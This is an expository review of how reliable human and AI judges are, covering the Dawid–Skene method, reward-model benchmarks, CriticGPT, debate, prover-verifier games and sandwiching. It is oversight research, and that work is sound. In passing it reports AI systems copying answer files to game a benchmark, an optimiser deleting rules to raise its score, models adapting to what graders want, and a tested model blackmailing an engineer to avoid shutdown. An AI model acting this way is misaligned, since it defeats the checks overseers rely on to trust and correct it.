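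In the model's units, a fall in accuracy from 10 to 7 lowers an answer's approval by 0.29, and one extra standard deviation of length raises it by 0.39. Making up for the lost accuracy therefore takes about three-quarters of a standard deviation of length, which, judging from the spread of lengths in the data, means an answer roughly two and a half times as long. A fall from 10 to 3 lowers approval by 1.3, and an answer would have to be about fifty times as long to make up for it. Extra length can therefore offset a moderate flaw in voters' judgments, but it can't realistically do so when an answer is mostly wrong.

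We can't tell from these weights why voters tolerate errors. A low weight on accuracy could mean that people noticed a mistake and didn't mind, or that they never noticed it. The accuracy scores came from an AI model, and a second model put answers in the same broad band (low, middle or high) as the first 81% of the time. Mistakes in the scores would tend to make accuracy look less important to voters than it is. Repeating the analysis on programs with thorough tests would remove many of these mistakes.

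Leaving out the correctness term causes a different error. Arena's leaderboard has adjusted for style by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (*What Wins a Vote?*, 2026) tried such adjustments on about 127,000 votes from a French site. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but it did not bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability. The correlation with one broad index of capability was 0.72 before the adjustment and 0.64 after it. Better models may write longer and better organised answers. If so, a statistical model without a correctness term attributes the effect of quality to style.

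### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Researchers often have many judges but no trusted labels. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement among the judges. It starts by treating the majority verdict on each answer as provisionally true. It then calculates each judge's *s* and *f* against those verdicts, uses these rates to re-estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

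The process gives reliable judges more influence. If a judge approves 90% of correct answers (*s* = 0.9) and 30% of incorrect ones (*f* = 0.3), their approval triples the odds that an answer is correct. If *f* is 0.8 instead, their approval raises the odds by only an eighth. This works well when judges make different mistakes, because a careless judge will then often disagree with the others.

The method assumes that judges err independently of one another, both on correct answers and on incorrect ones. Suppose instead that four of five judges miss the same flaw. Of 100 answers, 50 are correct, 30 are obviously wrong and 20 contain the certificate flaw. The four judges test each program only against the real server, so they approve the 50 correct answers and the 20 insecure ones. The fifth also tries a forged certificate and judges all 100 correctly.

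| | True approval rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary judges, in reality | 100% | 40% |
| Four ordinary judges, as estimated | 100% | 0% |
| Fifth judge, in reality | 100% | 0% |
| Fifth judge, as estimated | 71% | 0% |

The majority approves 70 answers, and the method treats them as correct. It therefore estimates that the four ordinary judges make no errors and that the fifth wrongly rejects 20 correct answers. Repeating the steps changes nothing, because the estimates already fit the votes. Adding a few programs known to have the flaw would expose the mistake.

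Something similar seems to happen with AI judges. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, among others, on the nine models with strongly correlated errors, and it recovered little of the accuracy lost to those errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using a small trusted set to find shared errors and then choosing a voting method to suit them. When the researchers applied their selection procedure to eight new sets of factual claims, it selected plain majority voting every time, so more sophisticated voting methods may add little in practice.

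### Testing reward models and AI judges

Researchers can test a reward model or AI judge the same way they test a person, by giving it pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, and counting how often it prefers the correct one. Guessing would score about 50%. Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark from 2024, tests reward models both on people's votes and on answers whose correctness is known, because a model can predict votes well and still be poor at recognising errors.

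JudgeBench consists of pairs of answers, one objectively correct and the other not. Fiedler notes that early results ranged from near chance to around 80%. Those judges are now old, and newer ones do much better on RewardBench 2, a similar benchmark whose tasks include factual accuracy, mathematics and following precise instructions. On 400 pairs from it, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an average accuracy of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, compared with 66% for five small open models.

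The three strong judges come from different companies, yet they tended to fail on the same pairs. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their combined votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Their majority was right 93% of the time, hardly better than one judge alone. High accuracy does not protect against the shared blind spot in the previous example, and developers who ask a second leading model to confirm an answer will learn less than they might expect.

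AI judges can also exaggerate human weaknesses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how people and AI judges chose between two answers when one had been made worse in a particular way, such as by making it vaguer or more agreeable. People chose the overly agreeable answers about half the time, while the AI judges chose them roughly 75–85% of the time.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes similar leniency about code. One program reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, so it would eventually crash. An AI judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program contained passwords in plain text and silently discarded every error, which the judge praised as "defensive". Rewriting the judge's instructions four times brought no improvement. Keeping the same instructions but making the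 judge write its reasons before the score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 43% to 52%.

### Rewards that combine preference and correctness

Developers who train a model on preferences can add a reward for passing a verifier. Peng and colleagues (2025) proposed a system that adds checks of factual accuracy and instruction-following to a reward model's score. The added reward must be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors. Suppose a reward model gives a polished wrong program 1.0 and a plain correct one 0.6. Under the training formula in the section on RLHF, with λ = 0.2, training on these scores multiplies the odds of the wrong program over the correct one by e², or about 7. An extra 0.4 for passing the tests would make the scores equal, and training would leave the odds unchanged. An extra 1.0 would multiply the odds in favour of the correct program by e³,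 or about 20.

A stricter design gives no credit to a program that fails the tests and uses preferences only to choose among those that pass. Polish then can't make up for a detected error. But a faulty test that rejects correct programs does more damage under this rule, and neither design helps with an error the verifier can't detect, such as the flaw in the certificate code.

### Learning from what happens to code

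Trusted labels are expensive, but companies already have a substitute in their records of which code changes passed tests and which ones programmers merged or abandoned. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) used such records at Meta to improve an AI judge of code. The system runs the judge on past changes, finds where its verdicts differ from the outcomes, and has another model rewrite the judge's instructions. Every new reason to reject a change must come with a new reason to accept one, so that the judge doesn't drift towards rejecting everything.

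The researchers first tried this on changes with hidden tests. The judge could compare each change with a human programmer's solution but couldn't see the tests. On 85 new tasks, its true approval rate rose from 89% to 95% and its false approval rate fell from 50% to 36%. Its agreement with the tests, corrected for chance, rose from 0.36 to 0.60. Only 13 of the 85 changes were failures, so the false approval rates are rough estimates.

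In another set of 85 changes, the judge caught only 5 of 13 failures when it had no human solution to compare with. The researchers then showed a second model, called the teacher, the same changes and their outcomes. The teacher had to explain each outcome from the visible code or abstain. It abstained on none of the successes and on 12 of the 13 failures, each time because the change looked correct.

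People did no better. Two teams of engineers judged 56 changes without seeing the human solution, spending about five minutes on each. They called 54% of the failing changes and 53% of the passing ones (21 of 40 ratings) correct. Because *s* and *f* were practically equal, their approval had no value as evidence. The researchers deliberately included many failures that the teacher couldn't explain, but both teams also missed 10 of the 11 that it could explain. Faulty tests may also account for some of the "failures".

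In the second part of the study, which used merge decisions, Shahidi and colleagues let the teacher remove outcomes it couldn't explain from the code, such as a change abandoned because it duplicated another. To test this, they randomly reversed 25% of the labels in one set, and the teacher's removals cut the share of wrong labels to 20%. The teacher was much better at detecting good changes labelled as failures than bad changes labelled as successes. It kept 19 of the 22 abandoned changes that had been relabelled as merged, so code that merely looks right would mostly stay in the training data as an example of success.

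After the judge was retrained on the cleaned labels, its agreement with merge decisions rose from 0.16 to 0.51 on 17 recent changes but fell from 0.50 to about zero on 16 changes from an older version of the workflow. These samples are tiny, but the fall is a good reason to remeasure a judge whenever the system it judges changes. A judge that learns to predict merges will also learn the reviewers' mistakes, so better agreement with the reviewers can't show that it recognises correct code more often.

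### Calibrating a judge of proofs

Proofs written in ordinary language are harder to check than programs, because no machine can run them. To score thousands of these proofs for *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, review each solution eight times, and they rejected it if even one review found a substantive error. To measure how well this worked, they had qualified mathematicians judge 600 of the solutions without seeing the AI's verdicts.

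The mathematicians found that 8.7% of the accepted solutions were wrong and that 18.1% of the rejected ones were right. Fang and colleagues call the first figure the false-acceptance rate, but it differs from *f*, the share of wrong solutions that the AI accepted. Since the AI accepted 42.3% of all solutions, it accepted about 79% of the right ones (*s* ≈ 0.79) and about 7% of the wrong ones (*f* ≈ 0.07).

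In their main result, the AI accepted 13% of the solutions from the original model and 44% of those from the model they had trained on textbooks. The formula corrects these to about 8% and 51%, so the improvement was probably larger than it looked. This assumes that the two models' errors are equally easy to spot. That assumption failed in Fiedler's biology comparison, and a trained model may well write more convincing wrong proofs.

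The calibration also shows a drawback of the strict rule. Accepting solutions with one objection out of eight would raise *s* to about 0.90 and *f* to about 0.12. The wider gap between the two rates would give a better estimate of how many solutions are correct. But about 12% of the accepted solutions would then be wrong, so the strict rule is better for someone who wants to rely on individual proofs.

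### When the reference labels are wrong

Two mathematicians who independently judged 180 of these solutions agreed on 89% of them. When both rejected a solution, they named the same step as the first error only 53% of the time. A third expert settled the disagreements, but labels of this quality will still contain mistakes, and every method in this section depends on the labels.

Random mistakes in the planted answers' labels make judges look worse than they are. Suppose that 10% of the planted answers labelled correct are wrong, and 10% of those labelled wrong are correct. If judges approve 90% of correct answers (*s*) and 40% of wrong ones (*f*), they will appear to approve 85% and 45%. The formula will then give 75% correct answers when the true figure is 70%, and 100% when it is 90%. Planting more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

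Mistakes that the labels share with the judges are more dangerous, because they make the judges look better. Suppose the judges approve 40 of 100 wrong answers, and 20 of those 40 have a silent defect that the tests used for labelling also miss. The tests would label these 20 as correct, so the judges' false approval rate would appear to be 20 out of 80, or 25%, instead of 40%. The corrected figure would then estimate how many answers pass the tests rather than how many are correct.

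A system that learns from bad labels can end up worse than it started. Wahi describes a contract-review program whose reference labels contained a bug that marked some violations as "compliant". The program correctly reported that one contract lacked required tax clauses, which counted as a mistake under the faulty label. An automatic optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the program's instructions to improve its score.

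Wahi also gives an example of how a small trusted set can mislead. One version of the AI code judge matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune it, but on only 52% of all 54. Senior engineers had scored the 15, and a model imitating them had scored the other 39. Some of the drop must come from the judge having adapted to the 15, but errors in the imitated scores could also account for part of it, and the two percentages aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

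One case in a set of 47 contract cases had a bad label that, by accident, required the program to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, so the label helped expose cheating when some runs scored 47 out of 47. The programs had found files containing the expected answers and copied them. When Wahi removed access to the files, the score fell to 68%.

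Rechecking every label would defeat the purpose of having a small trusted set. It makes sense to start with the items where otherwise reliable judges disagree with the label, since those are the most likely to be mislabelled. This won't find defects that the judges miss and the labels don't record. Finding those requires a new kind of check, such as the forged certificate.

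## Can help for non-expert judges be tested on checkable tasks and then trusted elsewhere?

Knowing how often judges err doesn't improve their judgment. Someone who can't read Java will still approve the certificate code. A company that knows this can give the approval less weight, or it can help the judge with a warning, a written critique or an AI model that argues the other side. Researchers can measure whether this help works on tasks with known answers, but they mostly want to use it where nobody has the answers.

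### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a way to run such tests, called sandwiching. The AI model is better at a task than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group uses the aid being tested to try to get good work out of the model, and the experts only judge the result at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers first train a model to write short functions. People who can't program then try to reach the same standard by some other process. If they succeed, the process has made up for their lack of expertise.

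Testing help for non-expert judges requires experts who know the answers, because otherwise no one could tell whether the judges were right or had been misled. The judges must not already know the answers, or they wouldn't need the help. The experts also can't supply any data during the process, because a method that relies on their corrections would be useless on a task that has no experts. In programming, a set of tests can replace the experts, which makes the experiment cheaper.

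Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with multiple-choice questions. Scalable oversight is supervision that still works when AI systems are better at the task than their supervisors. Participants could chat with an AI assistant but not retrain it, and published answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions in specialised subjects. Another answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each.

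| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the assistant, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

These accuracies are out of date because the assistant was a 2022 model, but the participants' overconfidence is still a warning. When their weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. Some participants accepted the assistant's false claims because the claims sounded plausible and they had little means of checking them.

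Bowman and colleagues excluded the best of the five people in each group, who had scored 84% and 89% without help. These people were too capable to serve as non-experts, but leaving them out makes it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible on a task without known answers. They don't seem to have learned much from seeing the answers, as their accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves.

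*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the idea to software, where the non-experts are users who can't fully describe the program they want or check the one they get. An expert who took no part in the work then judges how closely the result matches what the user intended.

### Security warnings beside the code

Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, tested an aid for people who copy code from Stack Overflow. They trained a neural network on encryption code that experts had labelled, and used it to add warnings to a version of the site. Each warning linked to similar examples in which the network had found no common flaw. These had a green box and a check mark. If someone copied an insecure example anyway, the rest of the page blurred as a reminder.

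Twenty-seven students had an hour to complete five short programming tasks. Sixteen used the modified site and 11 used the ordinary one, and the researchers didn't mention security to either group. One task was to make a program accept a particular server's certificate and reject all others, so code that trusts every certificate would be insecure. With the warnings, 77% of the submissions for this task were secure, compared with 33% without them. For the task of creating an encryption key, the figures were 85% and 40%.

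The paper gives p < 0.001 for both differences, which doesn't fit groups this small. The percentages correspond to at most 13 submissions with the warnings and 10 without, and an ordinary chi-square test on those numbers gives p-values of about 0.04 for the certificate and 0.03 for the key. The effect across all five tasks was also significant (p < 0.01), so the warnings probably helped, but it is hard to say how much.

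The warnings made little difference to the choice of cipher, which most people got right anyway, and two other tasks still went badly. In the first, only 46% of submissions securely created an initialisation vector, random data that stops identical messages from looking identical once encrypted. Four people had reused insecure code that the network had wrongly recommended, and others had unsafely combined pieces of two sound examples, filling the vector with an empty array from unrelated code. In the second, only 38% of submissions chose a secure version of TLS, and all the insecure ones came from code that carried a clear warning.

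A better network would have prevented the wrong recommendations, but it wouldn't have helped the people who ignored a correct warning. It also couldn't have stopped anyone from combining safe examples into unsafe code, because it evaluated each example separately.

### Written critiques

A system of this kind is limited to flaws like those in its training examples. A language model can instead read a particular program and describe whatever seems wrong with it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to do this.

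The researchers behind CriticGPT needed programs with known errors, so they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The same programmers then compared several critiques of the altered code. Because they had inserted the bug, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to score well on it.

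One program in the study was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked that the file's full path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed out this problem with similarly named folders. A person who tested the program with one file inside the folder and one somewhere completely different would have seen nothing wrong.

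CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For errors ChatGPT had made on its own, programmers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. People who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own but contained fewer false alarms.

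The false alarms are the method's main weakness, since a judge who believes one will reject good code. McAleese and colleagues reduced them but say they remained quite common. They also used mostly short programs and did not study bugs spread over many lines. CriticGPT is long out of date, and current models would surely find more of these errors. But this experiment can't show whether people can tell a real bug from an invented one when a much stronger model describes both.

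When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without the inserted bugs, those critics did far worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect this was because raters agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for. This is a bad sign for uncheckable tasks, where raters never have a known error to look for.

### Debate in front of a non-expert

A judge who can't assess a critique might do better if another model can attack it. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and the judge picks one. A false answer should be harder to defend than a true one against an able opponent.

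In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which had the text, argued for different answers over three rounds. A program marked each quotation that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told the judges to trust only the marked quotations.

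Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with no help. They were right 78% of the time in consultancy, where they heard from only one model, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. After a debate, judges were at least 75% confident on about two-thirds of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

The researchers then selected more persuasive arguments, using AI judges to keep the cost down. This made the judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. The drop in accuracy resembles what happened in the training experiments, where models learned to win approval for wrong answers. At least in these stories, having an opponent with access to the same evidence seems to have made persuasiveness help the truth.

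When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the model defending the right one had picked weak quotations. A more serious limitation is that the judges lacked only access to the text. They could understand any passage they were shown, whereas someone who can't program gains little from an accurate quotation of Java. The marked quotations also served as a small verifier, and Khan and colleagues say that without them a model could have invented a story to support its answer.

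Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested newer models on a task closer to reviewing code. A weaker AI model saw the whole problem and a stronger model's solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. It heard either from only the model that wrote the solution or also from a critic, which was free to agree. The problems came from programming contests and a set of logic puzzles, so the researchers could check every verdict.

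| Stronger model / judge | Task | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
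| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The gain is measured in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and on wrong solutions. In the first three pairings, the false approval rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. The last two differences could easily be due to chance.

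A wider gap in ability did not guarantee a larger gain. Qwen3-4B was 13 points behind its stronger model and gained nothing, while Qwen3.5-35B was only 8.5 points behind and gained 14. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge did much less checking after receiving a critique and treated the objection as one more opinion to summarise. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings and the two conditions always held or failed together.

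Letting the models reply to each other added no measurable benefit. One independent critique gave almost all the benefit, so this form of debate is very similar to the written critiques above.

Human judges also benefited from debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), but they were still wrong more than two times in five. In two studies of human judges, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people are hard to help when they can already see an answer from an AI system they know is usually right, which is the normal situation for a programmer with a coding agent.

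### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

The other way to help judges is to change what they judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school arithmetic problems in a way that a much smaller model could check.

Each round of training began by teaching the small model, the checker, to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. Training then rewarded the large model for convincing the checker, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The checker's next round of training included these new solutions, so it had to learn to recognise the latest wrong ones, even when they were convincing.

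An ideal checker would accept every solution from the helpful role and reject every wrong solution that a model of the same kind could produce, even if that model were trying to mislead it. Its true approval rate would be 100% and its false approval rate zero. This standard is stricter than an ordinary false approval rate, which is an average over whatever wrong answers turn up. Kirchner and colleagues aimed only to get closer to this ideal.

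Contractors were given 45 seconds to judge each solution, to test whether the training helped people as well. A model trained only to get the right final answer became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually unreadable, and the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. The model trained with the checker produced solutions that stayed as easy to judge as they had been at the start. It solved more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to spot, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

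The method also depended on the size of the checker, measured by the computing power used to train it. It worked when the checker was about a thousandth the size of the large model. With a checker a tenth as large as that one, training became unstable, and a checker as big as the large model didn't become harder to fool over the rounds. Any current model can solve these arithmetic problems, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The training also needed the correct answer to every problem, and the researchers didn't test whether the readable style carried over to other subjects.

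### Reasons to expect the results to carry over

When judging a program, a business plan or a medical argument, it helps to notice unsupported claims, work through an example and ask what would have to be true for the conclusion to fail. An aid that works by encouraging these habits should also be useful where no test exists. For example, a person who has learned to ask a critic for an input that breaks a program can ask for a counterexample to an argument.

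The most direct evidence comes from McAleese and colleagues, who trained CriticGPT on code and then ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When the critique identified a problem, a second reviewer saw the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that badly.

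The critic had clearly learned something useful outside code, but the two percentages aren't a fair comparison. The 24% includes only answers the critic had flagged, which were probably worse to begin with. The reviewers had also just read an argument against the answer, and there was no verifier to check whether the argument was right, so some of the difference may be due to persuasion.

Other results show transfer between judges. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check. In the debate experiments, arguments selected to persuade one AI judge also made other AI judges more accurate. Both findings suggest that different judges share some strengths and weaknesses. But the tasks stayed the same, so neither is much evidence of whether help that works on arithmetic or science fiction would also work on a subject without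 an answer key.

Researchers also study whether models trained or supervised on easy problems do well on hard ones. Kirchner and colleagues expect that practice on varied tasks with known answers could help on tasks without them. This is reasonable, but researchers can score easy-to-hard experiments only if they also know the answers to the hard problems. The experiments can therefore show that an ability extends to harder checkable tasks, but concluding that it extends to uncheckable ones takes a further assumption.

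*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* reports that the benefit of debate carried over to related subtopics, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, had a p-value of 1.0, so it is no evidence of transfer. The questions also had known answers, so the result could not show transfer to tasks that can't be checked.

### Reasons to doubt it

Researchers choose tasks for these experiments because someone can settle the answers, and errors in such tasks are probably easier to see than errors in others. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. That was sensible for scoring the debates, but it removed the questions on which careful readers disagree. Bowman and colleagues earlier used questions from the same collection without this filter. Their participants reported that the assistant was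 good at finding facts in a story but tended to invent things more when questions were more open to interpretation.

Judges detect some kinds of defect much more often than others, so an error rate measured on the wrong mixture of defects can be badly wrong. For example, judges might catch 80% of errors with visible symptoms but only 20% of silent ones. If 90% of the errors in the test material are visible, the judges' false approval rate will be 26%. If only half the errors in their real work are visible, the rate there will be 50%, and a correction formula that uses the 26% from the test will overstate how many answers are correct.

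The problem is worse if real work contains a kind of error that the test leaves out. Suppose judges approve 30% of the wrong answers in the test, and a quarter of the wrong answers in real work are of the missing kind. Their false approval rate in real work could then be anywhere from 22.5%, if they catch all of the missing kind, to 47.5%, if they catch none. Adding more test items of the familiar kinds can't narrow this range, and in practice nobody knows what share of the errors is missing from the test.

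Splitting a difficult question into smaller ones may help, but the smaller ones may also be hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether an AI system is secretly pursuing its own aims. Part of that is judging how much a particular experiment reveals about the system, and experts may disagree about this too. Splitting is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but someone has to show that this is true.

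Mathematical guarantees face the same difficulty. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses conversations in which a person questions an AI model over several rounds. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. If these rates are at most 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one round at most 30% of the time and four independent rounds less than 1% of the time. If the true rates are 50% and 20%, the limit for four rounds is 24%. The method can't supply these rates, so someone has to measure them for each use, which requires cases with known answers.

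Some questions have no right answer that an expert could withhold. Two people can disagree about whether a speech is moving, or how much of a budget should go to a distant emergency, without either being mistaken. On such questions, a non-expert who comes to agree with the expert has not necessarily become a better judge.

Judges may also behave differently when they know that nobody can check them, because they have less reason to keep looking for mistakes they will never find out about. In an experiment, they often know that a right answer exists, and they may get feedback or a bonus. In Dissanayake's study, programmers caught more silent defects after seeing how their first solutions had performed, although practice could also explain the improvement.

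### Could models learn which tasks are checked?

Models could also learn to treat checked and unchecked tasks differently. If developers reward a model for passing tests on programs and for pleasing people everywhere else, it could learn to write correct programs and persuasive essays without any general tendency to be accurate. A developer who measured its honesty only on programs would get a good result that did not apply to the essays. This is a realistic worry because, as training went on, the versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues examined responded more strongly to what they believed their grader wanted.

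*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem in older Claude models. In tests that used fictional dilemmas, AI models had sometimes done seriously wrong things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training models on cases resembling these tests improved their scores but not their behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own worked better, reducing its misbehaviour in the tests to almost nothing even though the training cases looked quite different from them.

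Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given the same training in how to behave can still adopt different values, depending on earlier training on documents that discussed how they were meant to behave. The same training can therefore generalize in different ways, and performance on the training examples alone doesn't show which way.

These experiments trained models, not human judges, and people may generalise differently. Still, they give some reason to suspect that drilling reviewers on planted certificate flaws would mostly teach them to find certificate flaws. Teaching reviewers why a check needs to fail when something is wrong might carry over to more tasks, but none of the studies above tried this with people.

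### Experiments that would test transfer

Researchers can test part of the assumption by holding out a whole class of defect. For example, they could develop an aid on rounding errors and missing cases, then try it on programs that accept forged certificates. A random split of the examples is a much easier test, because the test items closely resemble the training examples. The network that Fischer and colleagues used for the warnings had passed this easier kind of test. It scored 0.98 for initialisation vectors, where 1 means perfect separation of secure and insecure code, but its wrong recommendations still misled four people.

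If an aid lowered the false approval rate from 50% to 30% on familiar defects but only to 48% on the held-out class, judges would have learned little beyond how to spot the familiar defects. The researchers could repeat the experiment, leaving out a different class each time. If the benefit varied widely between classes, the average would be a poor predictor of the benefit on a new class. Testing 20 programs from each of ten classes is therefore more useful here than testing 200 programs from one.

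To find out whether judges behave differently when nobody can check them, researchers could hide the verifier from half of them. Those judges would believe that there was no answer key and would get no feedback until the end. The others would do the same task expecting to have their verdicts checked and to see the results. The first group's error rate would be the better estimate for uncheckable work. The researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards, and it might not work twice on the same people.

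McAleese's test outside code needs a different fix, which is a control group that reviews the same flagged answers without the critiques. Comparing the two groups would separate the effect of the critiques from the effect of how the answers were chosen. The researchers could also attach false critiques to answers they knew were good. If reviewers marked those answers down too, some of the 24% was probably due to persuasion.

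Another approach is to ask judges questions that nobody can answer yet, record their verdicts and confidence, and score them once the answers are known. Companies often settle design questions with an A/B test, in which they randomly show each user one of two versions of a page and compare the results. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 people with at least two years' experience of such tests judged 50 of them without knowing the outcomes. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and the verdicts they were most confident about were right 49.3% of the time.

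A majority vote of the 15 experts was right on 24 of the 50 tests. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* attributes this to errors the experts shared. That may well be part of the reason, but a majority of people guessing independently would also be right about half the time. An AI judge that could decline to answer did somewhat better on the half of the tests it answered. Its agreement with the outcomes, corrected for chance, was 0.31, with an uncertainty range from just above zero to 0.56.

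Old Stack Overflow votes would allow a similar study without the wait. Researchers could take answers whose flaws were discovered years later, such as the XML code that Jallow and colleagues traced, and count only the votes cast before the first warning, when nobody had yet shown the answer to be wrong. But these answers are a selected sample too, because people find flaws mostly in code that somebody had a reason to re-examine. Similarly, companies tend to run A/B tests on changes whose effects they can't predict, so experts who perform at chance on those changes may do better on other decisions.
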